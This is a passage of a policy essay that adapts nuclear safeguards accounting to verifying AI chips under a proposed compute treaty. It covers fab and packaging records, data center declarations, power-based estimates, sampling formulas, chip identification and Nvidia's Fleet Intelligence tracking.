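Fabs that make AI chips also make processors for smartphones and other products, so inspectors have to know which wafers are for AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that a chip's function is hard to determine from its outward appearance, but that current AI chips are easy to recognize by their large memory and specialized circuits. Both claims can be true, but the memory helps inspectors only after it has been attached to the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing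 Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes a similar problem for chip manufacturers. A customer's contract may forbid the fab to analyze the design file, and even with the file, it can be hard to judge how fast the chip will be.

Packaging is the best place for the main account. At that stage the finished chip can be tested, and inspectors can check the number of chips against the dies and memory that went into them. Packaging also determines how many dies make up one chip. An H100 contains one large die, whereas Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C each contain two, so a count of dies would overstate the number of chips.

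But accounting has to begin earlier for any die that leaves the fab before packaging. Under paragraph 34(c), nuclear accounting starts when material leaves the plant. By the same logic, accounting for a working AI die should begin when the fab ships it to another company, while a fab that packages its own dies could wait until the final test. Fabs and memory makers would still report their wafers, rejects and stacks, much as states report on their uranium mines. The extra data would cost little to collect compared with keeping full accounts for every wafer, and it would make a secret packaging line harder to supply.

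### The draft treaty's production article

Scher and colleagues want monitoring to start with fabrication. Article VI of their draft treaty covers memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would then follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. If a plant's chips can't be tracked this way, it would have to stop making AI chips until they can. The treaty's technical body would also oversee the closure or conversion of a plant, so that its machines don't disappear.

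Transfers of chips between members would normally be approved. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole executive council, because chips wear out in a few years while a fab can keep producing them for much longer. Otherwise, a state could join the treaty, build up its own supply chain and then leave. To limit that risk further, the council could cap the number of AI chips produced each year. Exports of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members would normally be refused.

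Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to hold a missile. A box of wafers fits in a car, so monitoring the gates of a fab would work only if inspectors could also check much smaller loads. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. If monitoring proved infeasible, the fallback would be to ban new AI chips, which would also rule out their peaceful uses.

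### American licenses for fabs and packagers

BIS's January 2025 rule for chip manufacturers already applies at the fab. BIS had earlier told fabs to be suspicious of orders for chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a faster product.

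The rule therefore presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips, whatever the customer says. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the presumption applies to logic chips made with the 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. A fab can overcome it if BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorized. Otherwise, the fab can package the die itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries and make certain attestations, or an approved packaging company can attest to the finished chip's characteristics. BIS chose criteria that the companies can check. A fab knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

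The House Select Committee on China complained in 2026 that it was unclear whether fabs could still ship bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without these checks. The November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), appears to settle the question. National Law Review explains that it requires a license to send controlled advanced chips to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. The rule also narrows the packaging-based routes for designers based in, or owned from, certain countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Israeli designers, for example, cannot qualify as authorized, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

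A controlled chip stays controlled when another company builds it into a foreign board or server, much as uranium stays under safeguards as it moves from powder to fuel assembly. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether a sale may go ahead, and it does not require fabs to balance wafers against dies, rejects and finished chips. If a fab underreported its yield, BIS would have no other figure to check the report against.

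Another American rule does count finished products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of certain chips to China in proportion to sales in the United States and requires an outside laboratory to test the chips. Such a limit is easiest to apply after chips are packaged, because their performance is known by then.

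### China's own production

A register based on TSMC's output would miss chips made in China. SMIC manufactures Ascend dies for Huawei, and Chinese companies can package them. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, one packaging company, Tongfu, holds a permanent license to use technology from the American chip designer AMD at plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia. The foundation considers Tongfu beyond the reach of current American controls.

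Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and outside estimates vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The first figure is a forecast and the second is a plan, so neither can replace a count of what the factories produced.

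The dies from TSMC make the estimates even less certain. Two million dies, the fewest that "millions" could mean, would be enough for a million 910C chips, five times Kessler's figure for a year's output. Huawei could have stored the dies and packaged them over several years. An analyst would then underestimate China's supply of AI chips by looking only at SMIC's capacity, and could overestimate that capacity by counting finished Ascend chips.

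Memory may offer outsiders a better check. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and Chinese companies have struggled to make their own. Records of earlier memory exports could give a rough upper limit on how many large AI chips China could have assembled without domestic or smuggled supplies. That limit will become less useful as Chinese memory production grows.

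If China joined a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would need the same access to SMIC as to TSMC. If it did not join, other governments would have to estimate its undeclared production from intelligence rather than through accountancy.

### The opening inventory

Even perfect production records would cover only chips made after accounting began. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China, and no international register recorded where they went. If an opening inventory missed 1 percent of them, 40,000 chips would be unaccounted for. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week.

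The draft treaty allows 120 days for the first register of chips, compared with 30 days for a state's initial report to the IAEA. The register would list the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available and a description of how they are connected. The extra time is reasonable because many private companies own chips, and governments may have to move small clusters into monitored facilities before the deadline.

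To find the chips, governments could require owners to report them, then compare the reports with sales records and interview people who build data centers. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. They also consider setting earlier deadlines for the largest data centers, which would match the inspectors' abilities but give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

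The first register would leave out chips in small groups. Scher and colleagues do not expect many of these to be missing after governments have listed the larger clusters, though they give no estimate. Twenty unregistered groups of 15 chips would be legal while separate, but someone could combine them into a 300-chip cluster.

Inspectors could test how complete the register is by starting from production:

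Chips not located = chips produced − chips found − chips shown to be destroyed

If Nvidia's records showed 4 million chips, inspectors found 3.8 million and owners could prove that they had destroyed 100,000, the remaining 100,000 would be unaccounted for. Some would be on a scrap heap or in groups small enough to be legal, and others might be in a secret data center. Inspectors could not tell from the calculation which were which, but they would know how large the problem might be.

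The IAEA's best-known attempt to rebuild an account like this was in South Africa. The country joined the NPT in July 1991 and sent its initial report that October. It had enriched uranium outside full safeguards since the 1970s, so inspectors had to check whether the plant had produced more than the government declared. They studied years of operating records and compared the uranium that had entered the plant with the enriched product and depleted waste. Their first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in uranium-235.

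In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government had destroyed many documents about the weapons, but the enrichment plant's operating records survived, and the government gave inspectors wide access to sites and staff. Later that year, the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration. It also cautioned that proving an inventory complete is inherently difficult in a country with a long nuclear history.

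Chip records have some advantages over South Africa's. They are recent, and several companies in different countries hold records of the same transactions. TSMC knows how many dies it shipped, the memory makers know how many stacks they sold, and Nvidia knows how many chips it received. Inspectors could probably work out total production quite accurately if the companies cooperated.

Tracing where chips went would be harder than verifying South Africa's past uranium enrichment. Inspectors there could measure the depleted uranium, which was physical evidence of how much the plant had enriched. A chip that a broker resold twice leaves no comparable evidence at the factory, and the last buyer may have kept no records. South Africa had also given up its weapons and wanted inspectors to believe it, whereas a government hiding a cluster would have a strong reason to get rid of its records.

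Chips missed in an opening inventory would eventually fail, whereas highly enriched uranium that inspectors missed in 1991 would still be usable in a bomb today. The unregistered share of the world's chips would therefore shrink, provided that all new production was accounted for. But better algorithms would let the surviving unregistered chips do more, so governments could not rely on the problem disappearing with time.

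## Data centers as accounting areas

A chip register has to assign every chip to a place, so inspectors must decide where one account ends and the next begins. Staff must be able to measure every transfer across the boundary of a nuclear material balance area. At the fuel plant in the earlier example, a boundary halfway along a pipe with no flow meter would be useless, because staff could weigh the powder at both ends but couldn't distinguish a loss at one end from an unmeasured transfer to the other.

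The IAEA prefers to draw the boundaries of an accounting area where walls, seals and cameras help ensure that every transfer is recorded. It can combine several areas into one account, even if they are on different sites. If a process step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around it. Small amounts of material scattered among places such as laboratories can share a "catch-all" area, in which each location is often a separate measurement point.

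### Building, cluster, owner or tenant

A data center building is the closest match to a nuclear accounting area. It has only a few exits large enough for a 130 kg server, and its chip count changes only when someone moves chips in or out.

Cables and switch settings define the boundary of a cluster, so an operator can split a cluster or join two together without moving a chip. If each cluster were an accounting area, inspectors would have to record every such change as a transfer. If each owner had an account instead, a sale would change the books even if the chip stayed in its rack. One owner may also have chips in a dozen countries, with no single boundary to watch. A cloud tenant, a customer who rents computing power, may get different chips every hour and so has no fixed inventory to count.

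| Accounting area | Colocation site with several owners | Training run across several sites | Chips in small rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | One account covers everyone | Each account balances, but none shows the whole run | Many tiny accounts, unless inspectors group them |
| Network-connected cluster | Separates owners only if their networks are separate | Covers the run while the sites are connected | Misses unconnected chips |
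| Owner | Several accounts in one hall | Works if one company owns all the chips | Depends on the owner's list of rooms |
| Cloud tenant | Misses owners who use their own chips | Works if one customer rents everything under one name | Misses chips that nobody rents |

At a colocation site, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own hardware. Suppose four companies each keep 2,500 H100s in locked cages in the same hall. If inspectors counted each company's chips on a different day, one company could hide a shortage of 200 by borrowing chips from a neighbor. The IAEA guards against the same kind of borrowing by inspecting several plants at once. If the building had a single account, with each cage as a counting point, and inspectors counted all the cages together, borrowing could not hide a shortage. The landlord would have to record what enters and leaves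 the building, and the companies would have to open their cages to inspectors.

Accounts kept for each building can't reveal a training run spread over several sites, so inspectors would also need a list of the data links between buildings. The draft treaty and the American export rule both treat some linked sites as one. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the network a firmer boundary by putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s working alone would need about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and more than six years for 10²⁵. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code, though they would need physical access to the hardware.

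The catch-all area is a useful model for small rooms. A university with 16 H100s in each of 12 buildings could have one account for all 192 chips. The draft treaty would exempt these rooms as long as they had no fast connection to each other and were not used together. Adding a third eight-chip server to any building would put that building over the limit.

The most workable arrangement is to count chips by building and record the owner and network connections of each group of chips. Tenant accounts can then track chip use in accelerator-hours.

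### What a design declaration would hold

Inspectors need to know how a nuclear plant works before they can set up an account for it, so the state provides design information on the plant's layout, the amount and flow of material, the features that contain it, and the accounting procedures. Operators supply the details on standard forms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version for reprocessing plants, the *Design Information Questionnaire* (2002), covers all process stages, storage areas, and points where material enters or leaves as product or waste.

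A data center's declaration could follow the same pattern:

| Item | What the operator would declare | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | Rooms, doors and loading docks | Hidden rooms and unlisted exits |
| Rack positions | Location and contents of each rack | Unlisted racks and unexplained gaps |
| Power feeds | Grid connections, transformers, generators and batteries | Equipment ratings and extra cables |
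| Cooling | Capacity of chillers, pumps and fans | Whether the cooling fits the declared power |
| Network layout | Links within the site and to other sites, with their speeds | Undeclared fiber connections |
| Chip types | Model and number of chips in each server | The contents of sample servers |

The IAEA first examines the declaration on paper, then visits the finished plant to confirm that the builders followed it. These visits are called design information verification, and inspectors repeat them periodically while the plant operates. The agency also lists the plant's essential equipment, including anything that affects what the plant can do. Its right to visit ends only when it has verified that the plant is decommissioned.

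For a data center, the list of essential equipment could include transformers, chillers and the main network switches. An operator who closed a site might remove the chips but leave this equipment working. Inspectors should then keep visiting, because someone could fill the empty hall with stolen chips within weeks.

### When a state must report a new site

Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements that accompany a state's safeguards agreement, sets how early the state must declare a new nuclear plant. The original version allowed the state to wait until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. Since nuclear plants take years to build, inspectors might not learn of one until it was nearly finished. In 1992, the IAEA's board approved a modified version that requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever comes first.

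Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in 2003 but went back to the older version in 2007, which the IAEA says no state can do on its own. In 2009, it emerged that Iran had been building an enrichment plant near Qom. Acton (2009) argued in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that Iran had broken the modified code by not reporting the plant. According to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*, Iran also withheld design information about reactors at Arak and Darkhovin.

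According to FDD (2024), the agency found in February 2024 that Iran had broken the modified code again by starting work on another reactor near Darkhovin. In 2025, Iran still denied that the code was a safeguards obligation. Soldier of the Pen's blog post *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025) quotes this denial and replies that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also voluntary, yet members take on obligations under it.

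States must also report important changes to existing plants. The agency complained that Iran had substantially changed how its Fordow plant, near Qom, produced highly enriched uranium without telling inspectors in advance. The change made it harder for inspectors to adjust their checks, so the agency increased its inspections there. The Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, reported that the head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the agency's report incorrect.

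A compute treaty would need a similar deadline, but data centers go up much faster than nuclear plants. Nvidia says xAI's Memphis cluster was built in 122 days, so under the old nuclear rule, a report due 180 days before the first chips arrived would have been due before work began. That rule would give inspectors plenty of warning for projects this fast.

A rule based on the decision to build gives even more warning when a project takes longer, but inspectors may find it hard to prove when a government or company made that decision. A treaty could instead use an event that leaves a record, such as a request for a large grid connection. Early reporting would also close a gap in the rules on hidden sites, because a state that secretly built a hall with 12 megawatts of power would be in violation before it installed any chips.

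### Power as a check on the number of chips

The power supply limits how many chips a site can run at once:

Maximum number of chips = site power ÷ total power per chip

The power total has to include each chip's share of the server, network, storage and cooling. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Scher and Thiergart estimate 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) gives about 300 megawatts for xAI's cluster after it had grown to 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. A site with inefficient cooling might need 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

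| Total power per H100 | H100s at a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|
| 1.2 kW | 83,000 |
| 1.5 kW | 67,000 |
| 1.8 kW | 56,000 |

The middle estimate is therefore 67,000 chips, with a range from about 17 percent below to 25 percent above. This range reflects plausible assumptions and is not a statistical margin of error. An operator could exceed the upper end by limiting each chip's power, which would allow more chips to run but slow them down.

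The operator's declaration also has to specify what the 100 megawatts cover. Some operators quote only the power available to computing equipment. If cooling takes another 20 percent, such a site needs 120 megawatts in total and could run 80,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each.

The type of chip makes an even bigger difference. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kilowatts for 72 chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling. A 100-megawatt site could run about 50,000 of these chips. Each is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 125,000 H100s. An inspector who knew the site's power but not its chip type could underestimate its computing capacity by almost half.

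Power is most useful for finding large errors in a declaration. If an operator declared 20,000 H100s at a 100-megawatt site, inspectors should ask what the remaining 70 megawatts were for. The operator might be waiting for a delivery, or might have another hall full of chips. But if the operator declared 60,000 and hid 10,000 more, the true total of 70,000 would be well within the range. The check doesn't help with very small clusters either, because 16 H100s need only about 24 kilowatts, which many ordinary buildings can supply. It also can't reveal chips in storage, since they use no power.

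### Gathering chips in declared clusters

Inspectors have fewer accounts to check when AI chips are kept in fewer buildings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore bring all clusters above its size limit into declared facilities. Each facility might, for instance, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. If a country still had too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could order it to combine them. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move.

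The draft also asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because mixing them could make it harder to check how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues compare this to the 1991 START I treaty, which banned intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites. They concede that separating the hardware may be more trouble than monitoring mixed sites.

Under the draft, companies could keep ownership of their chips. Large data centers would stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their hardware to a larger site and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do. If the US government wanted to own the chips itself, it could take them through eminent domain and compensate the owners.

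The 120-day deadline for registering and moving the chips looks tight. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centers within days or weeks, but they admit moving chips could take longer if declared sites need more capacity. Rehousing 10,000 H100s takes 12 to 15 megawatts of spare power. If no existing site has that much, someone would have to build one about as fast as xAI built its cluster.

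Chips may need to be consolidated only temporarily. Scher and colleagues see consolidation as the only feasible option for now, short of destroying the chips, because existing chips can't securely report their location and use. They cite an estimate that good mechanisms for this would take two to five years to develop, and think engineers could then add them to existing chips in another one to two years. Inspectors might then be able to monitor chips wherever they were.

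### Trade secrets, military sites and targets

A detailed design declaration could expose trade secrets. The network layout could show competitors how a company trains its models, and the chip count could show how fast the company is expanding. Nuclear companies have similar concerns, and the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. A state can also insist that inspectors read especially sensitive designs on its premises.

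Inspectors can enter sensitive areas of uranium enrichment plants under agreed limits. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5 percent or less, they can visit the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, take measurements and samples, and check seals, under arrangements that protect the technology. In a data center, inspectors could similarly read serial numbers and trace cables without logging in to a server. The draft treaty bars them from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility. These limits should protect code and model weights during a chip count, but the inspectorate would still learn the number of chips. Checking how the chips are used would require more access, which is why Baker and colleagues want tools that can analyze a company's data without revealing it.

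Armed forces have even stronger reasons to keep inspectors out. Comprehensive safeguards agreements cover only peaceful activities, but the draft treaty has no general exemption for military clusters. Some governments would probably reject it for that reason.

A compromise would be to count chips at the gate of a base, much as the IAEA can draw a special area around a secret process. This would limit how many chips the base had but not how they were used, and 5,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. The compromise could therefore work for a treaty that limits how many chips a country owns, but not for one that bans large training runs.

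A register of data centers could also serve as a list of targets. In June 2025, the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran that the country had declared to the IAEA. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, while the United States demanded access to a newly announced enrichment site, according to The National (2025). A government that expects an attack has a reason to delay telling inspectors about a new facility.

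Scher and colleagues reply that the largest data centers are already hard to hide and many are public knowledge. They also see vulnerability as an advantage, because a country is less likely to break the treaty if others can quickly disable its chips. They don't require data centers to be far from cities, since they expect other countries could shut one down without much harm to people nearby. Countries could keep the register confidential, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the missile coordinates they exchanged under START I.

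Keeping the register confidential would not protect a country from the treaty's other members, who would have access to it. The reply is also weaker for small clusters, which an enemy might never find without a declaration. Moving these clusters into a few large sites would make inspections easier, but a single attack could then destroy much more of a country's computing power. Governments that don't trust each other may accept this risk only if their rivals' chips are equally exposed.

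## Counting chips as individual items

A building's power supply gives only a rough limit on how many chips the building holds, so inspectors also have to count them. Nuclear inspectors count fuel in a similar way at a power reactor, where it comes in assemblies that stay intact. The IAEA calls such a site an item facility and uses item accountancy there, which means that inspectors count the items, identify them and test whether anyone has altered them.

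A large reactor might hold about 190 fuel assemblies, each about 4 meters long and containing roughly half a tonne of uranium. Every assembly has a serial number, and the operator's records have to show where each assembly is at any time, whether in the fresh fuel store, the reactor core or the pool where spent fuel cools. Inspectors compare these records with what they find, read serial numbers, and test assemblies with radiation detectors. In the pool, they can also look for the blue glow that spent fuel produces in water. As with the fuel plant's finished assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero.

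Many reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings. If an annual inspection falls while the core is closed, inspectors check that the seal from their last visit is intact and rely on the operator's list of the fuel inside. They verify the fuel when the core next opens.

### How far a chip resembles an assembly

This method requires each item to be individually identifiable. The IAEA treats fuel pellets as bulk material when nobody identifies each one, even though pellets are solid and countable. A finished AI chip has a serial number, so it can be treated as an item. Chips are even simpler to account for than fuel assemblies in one respect. A reactor burns uranium and creates plutonium, so the operator has to recalculate what each assembly contains, while an H100 still counts as one H100 after a year of use.

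But a chip is much easier to steal than a fuel assembly. A worker can carry several chips by hand, while moving an assembly takes a crane, and the radiation from recently used fuel could kill an unshielded person within minutes. Chips also emit no radiation that would distinguish them from dummies, so to test one, inspectors have to switch it on and make it perform a calculation that a cheaper chip could not do as fast.

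Staff can also move chips between servers in the same building. The total stays the same, but the list no longer shows where each chip is. The operator should have to halt all moves during an inspection so that staff can't present the same chip twice.

Seals could help, as they do for a closed reactor core. Inspectors could test every chip in a rack, seal the rack, and check only the seal on their next visit. But data center staff open racks to replace faulty parts much more often than reactor staff refuel, so inspectors would frequently have to retest the chips.

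### How many chips to check

Inspectors can test a random sample instead of every item. For a group of similar items, the IAEA estimates the sample size with this formula:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

N is the number of items on the list, d is the number missing, and b is the accepted chance of failing to find the loss. Inspectors round n up to a whole number. For nuclear material, the agency calculates d by dividing the amount it wants to detect by the average amount in each item.

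If inspectors pick n of the N entries on the operator's list, each missing item has a chance of 1 − n/N of not being picked, so the chance that they pick none of the d missing items is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and 750 are missing, about as many H100s as the American rule on remote access allows. To find the loss with 90 percent probability, inspectors have to check:

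n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/750)) ≈ 307 chips

They would therefore test only about 0.3 percent of the chips. A single missing chip is enough to show that the declaration is wrong, although it doesn't show how many others are gone. Smaller losses take far more work to find:

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 50 percent chance | Checks for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 93 | 307 |
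| 100 | 691 | 2,277 |
| 16 | 4,240 | 13,404 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 90,000 |

Sampling works better for chips than for spent fuel because a dangerous number of chips is much larger than a dangerous number of fuel assemblies. A spent assembly contains 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so two are enough for a significant quantity. In a pool of 500 assemblies, inspectors would have to test 342 to have a 90 percent chance of finding that two were missing.

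The same loss is harder to detect in a larger inventory. If a country had a million chips, inspectors would need 3,066 checks to detect that 750 were missing. That number would be the same whether the thief took them all from one site or a few from each of 20, provided that inspectors drew the sample from a list of all the country's chips.

The formula also assumes that a check always reveals a missing chip. If a dummy passed the test one time in five, inspectors would need 384 checks instead of 307. If dummies always passed, even testing all 100,000 chips would not reveal them. This is one reason the IAEA divides its sample between quick and precise tests.

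### Why servers and racks weaken the sample

Checking more than one chip per server adds little information about stolen servers, although it would be convenient for inspectors to open a few servers and test every chip inside. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, and a thief who takes the whole server takes all eight, so once inspectors have found one chip, the other seven are probably there too.

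Known cases suggest that chips often move in groups. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes a report in The Information that dealers had dismantled servers at data centers in Southeast Asia and rebuilt them in China. They allegedly preferred eight-chip servers because these were easier to transport. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this. Legal sales can involve larger groups. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes an Indonesian telecoms company buying 32 racks, containing about 2,300 chips, to serve a Chinese customer. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US export rules.

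The table shows how much the choice of sample matters for the same 100,000 chips. In the first column, a thief has taken 750 chips one at a time from different servers or racks. In the second, the thief has taken whole units, either 94 servers or 11 racks.

| Sample | Chance of finding single chips missing | Chance of finding whole units missing |
|---|---|---|
| One chip in each of 307 servers | 90 percent | 90 percent |
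| All 8 chips in each of 39 servers | 90 percent | 25 percent |
| All 72 chips in each of 5 racks | 93 percent | 4 percent |

All three samples cover at least 307 chips, but the last gives inspectors only five chances to pick a missing rack, so they should spread their checks over as many servers or racks as possible. If each rack holds 72 chips, they could also count every rack, because 100,000 chips fill only about 1,400 racks. A count would reveal a missing rack but not a rack full of dummies, so they would still have to test some chips.

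### Proving which chip it is

A printed serial number is the easiest identifier to check, and it can be useful long after a chip has left the factory. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of a server rack in loan documents from a company at a Shanghai data center. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reporters entered the number into a public warranty database. It matched a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte that held 72 advanced Nvidia chips. Shipping the rack to China without a US license would have been illegal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that such systems, which can weigh more than 1,500 kg, were too big to smuggle.

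Reporters could identify the manufacturer from the serial number, but not the route the equipment had taken. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer, then confirmed that it had shipped the equipment to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that another company disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site but gave no serial numbers. Reporters therefore could not trace those servers in the same way.

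A serial number on a rack doesn't prove which chips are inside, and anyone can copy a label onto a dummy. The chips sit under heat sinks, so inspectors can see their markings only if staff shut down the server and take it apart.

A cryptographic key is much harder to copy. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but not produce them. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The number is different each time, so an old signature won't work.

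However, someone who extracts the secret key can put it in another device, which will then pass as the original chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists protection against physical tampering, particularly by states, as an unsolved problem. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than impossible. This standard is reasonable when inspectors can visit and look for damage, but it gives less assurance when they only receive signed messages from another country.

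Inspectors could also identify a chip by its physical fingerprint. Tiny manufacturing differences cause some memory cells to settle into a particular pattern of zeros and ones when the power comes on. Inspectors could record this pattern at the packaging plant and compare it with a later reading. They could also photograph the fine texture of the chip's surface, much as they rely on the unique markings of a passive seal. The electronic pattern varies slightly with temperature and age, so the test has to accept enough mismatches for genuine chips to pass, but not so many that a different chip might pass too.

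| Method | What a successful check shows | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The label matches the list | Put a copied label on a dummy |
| Cryptographic key | A device with the chip's secret key answered | Extract the key, or forward the question to the chip elsewhere |
| Physical fingerprint | The object matches the factory record | Feed a stored copy of the pattern to the reader |
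| Signal delay | The device that answered is within a certain distance | Extract the key and leave a device that holds it nearby |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Even a genuine key doesn't show where the chip is. An operator in Malaysia could receive an inspector's question, forward it to a chip in Shanghai and send back the correct answer. The answer would take longer to arrive, so inspectors can use the delay to limit how far away the chip could be:

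Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur receives an answer after 8 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 800 km away. China's nearest province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be in China. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, would take at least 37 milliseconds.

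An owner can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The method works less well close to a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so an answer would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the other side. That leaves little time for the network equipment and the chip to respond.

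Nvidia has developed its own location check. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the check uses network delay and data from the chips, and Wccftech reports that it indicates the country where a chip is operating. Country-level precision could support a national account of chips but not a separate account for each data center. To distinguish two buildings 1 km apart, inspectors would need a trusted computer in one of them and timing accurate to about 10 microseconds.

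The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published a design for locating existing chips, which its *Compute Policy* describes as privacy-preserving and "reasonably tamper-proof". O'Gara and colleagues think location checks could let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips. This would help honest companies, which could otherwise face more visits or tighter export limits.

Governments can also track shipments without relying on the chip itself. Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products* describes a 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments at high risk of diversion to China. The trackers were usually in the packaging, so they could show where a shipment went but not where the chips were after unpacking.

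### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the first large system of this kind. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring the health of AI chips. The owner installs a program on each server, which sends data on the chips to an online service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says the program only reads data and can't change a server's settings, and it has published the source code so customers can check this.

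On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Fleet Intelligence also checks a cryptographic identity. Daily or on request, the chip signs a record of its hardware and firmware, and an Nvidia service compares the record with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The feature doesn't support the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so inspectors who used this feature would have to identify millions of older chips in some other way.

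The optional version was a weak defense against smuggling. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator could decline to install it and that Nvidia could not use it to disable a chip. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia by then required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll to become official partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the system for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

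Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data center chips at the time, according to The Standard's *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight*. That is a small share of the total, since Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how auditors would verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse.

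A smuggler is unlikely to keep the software running, so the most useful sign of a theft may be that a chip stops reporting. A chip may also stop reporting because it has failed or been switched off, but if the rules required every chip on a list to report daily, auditors would know which ones to look for. Daily reports could have helped expose the scheme described by The Information, in which Nvidia or its partners had allegedly installed and tested the chips before dealers took the servers apart. A single inspection after delivery would have found nothing wrong. Nvidia also plans to continue visiting customers after delivery, according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*.

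### What a seller's system proves to a rival state

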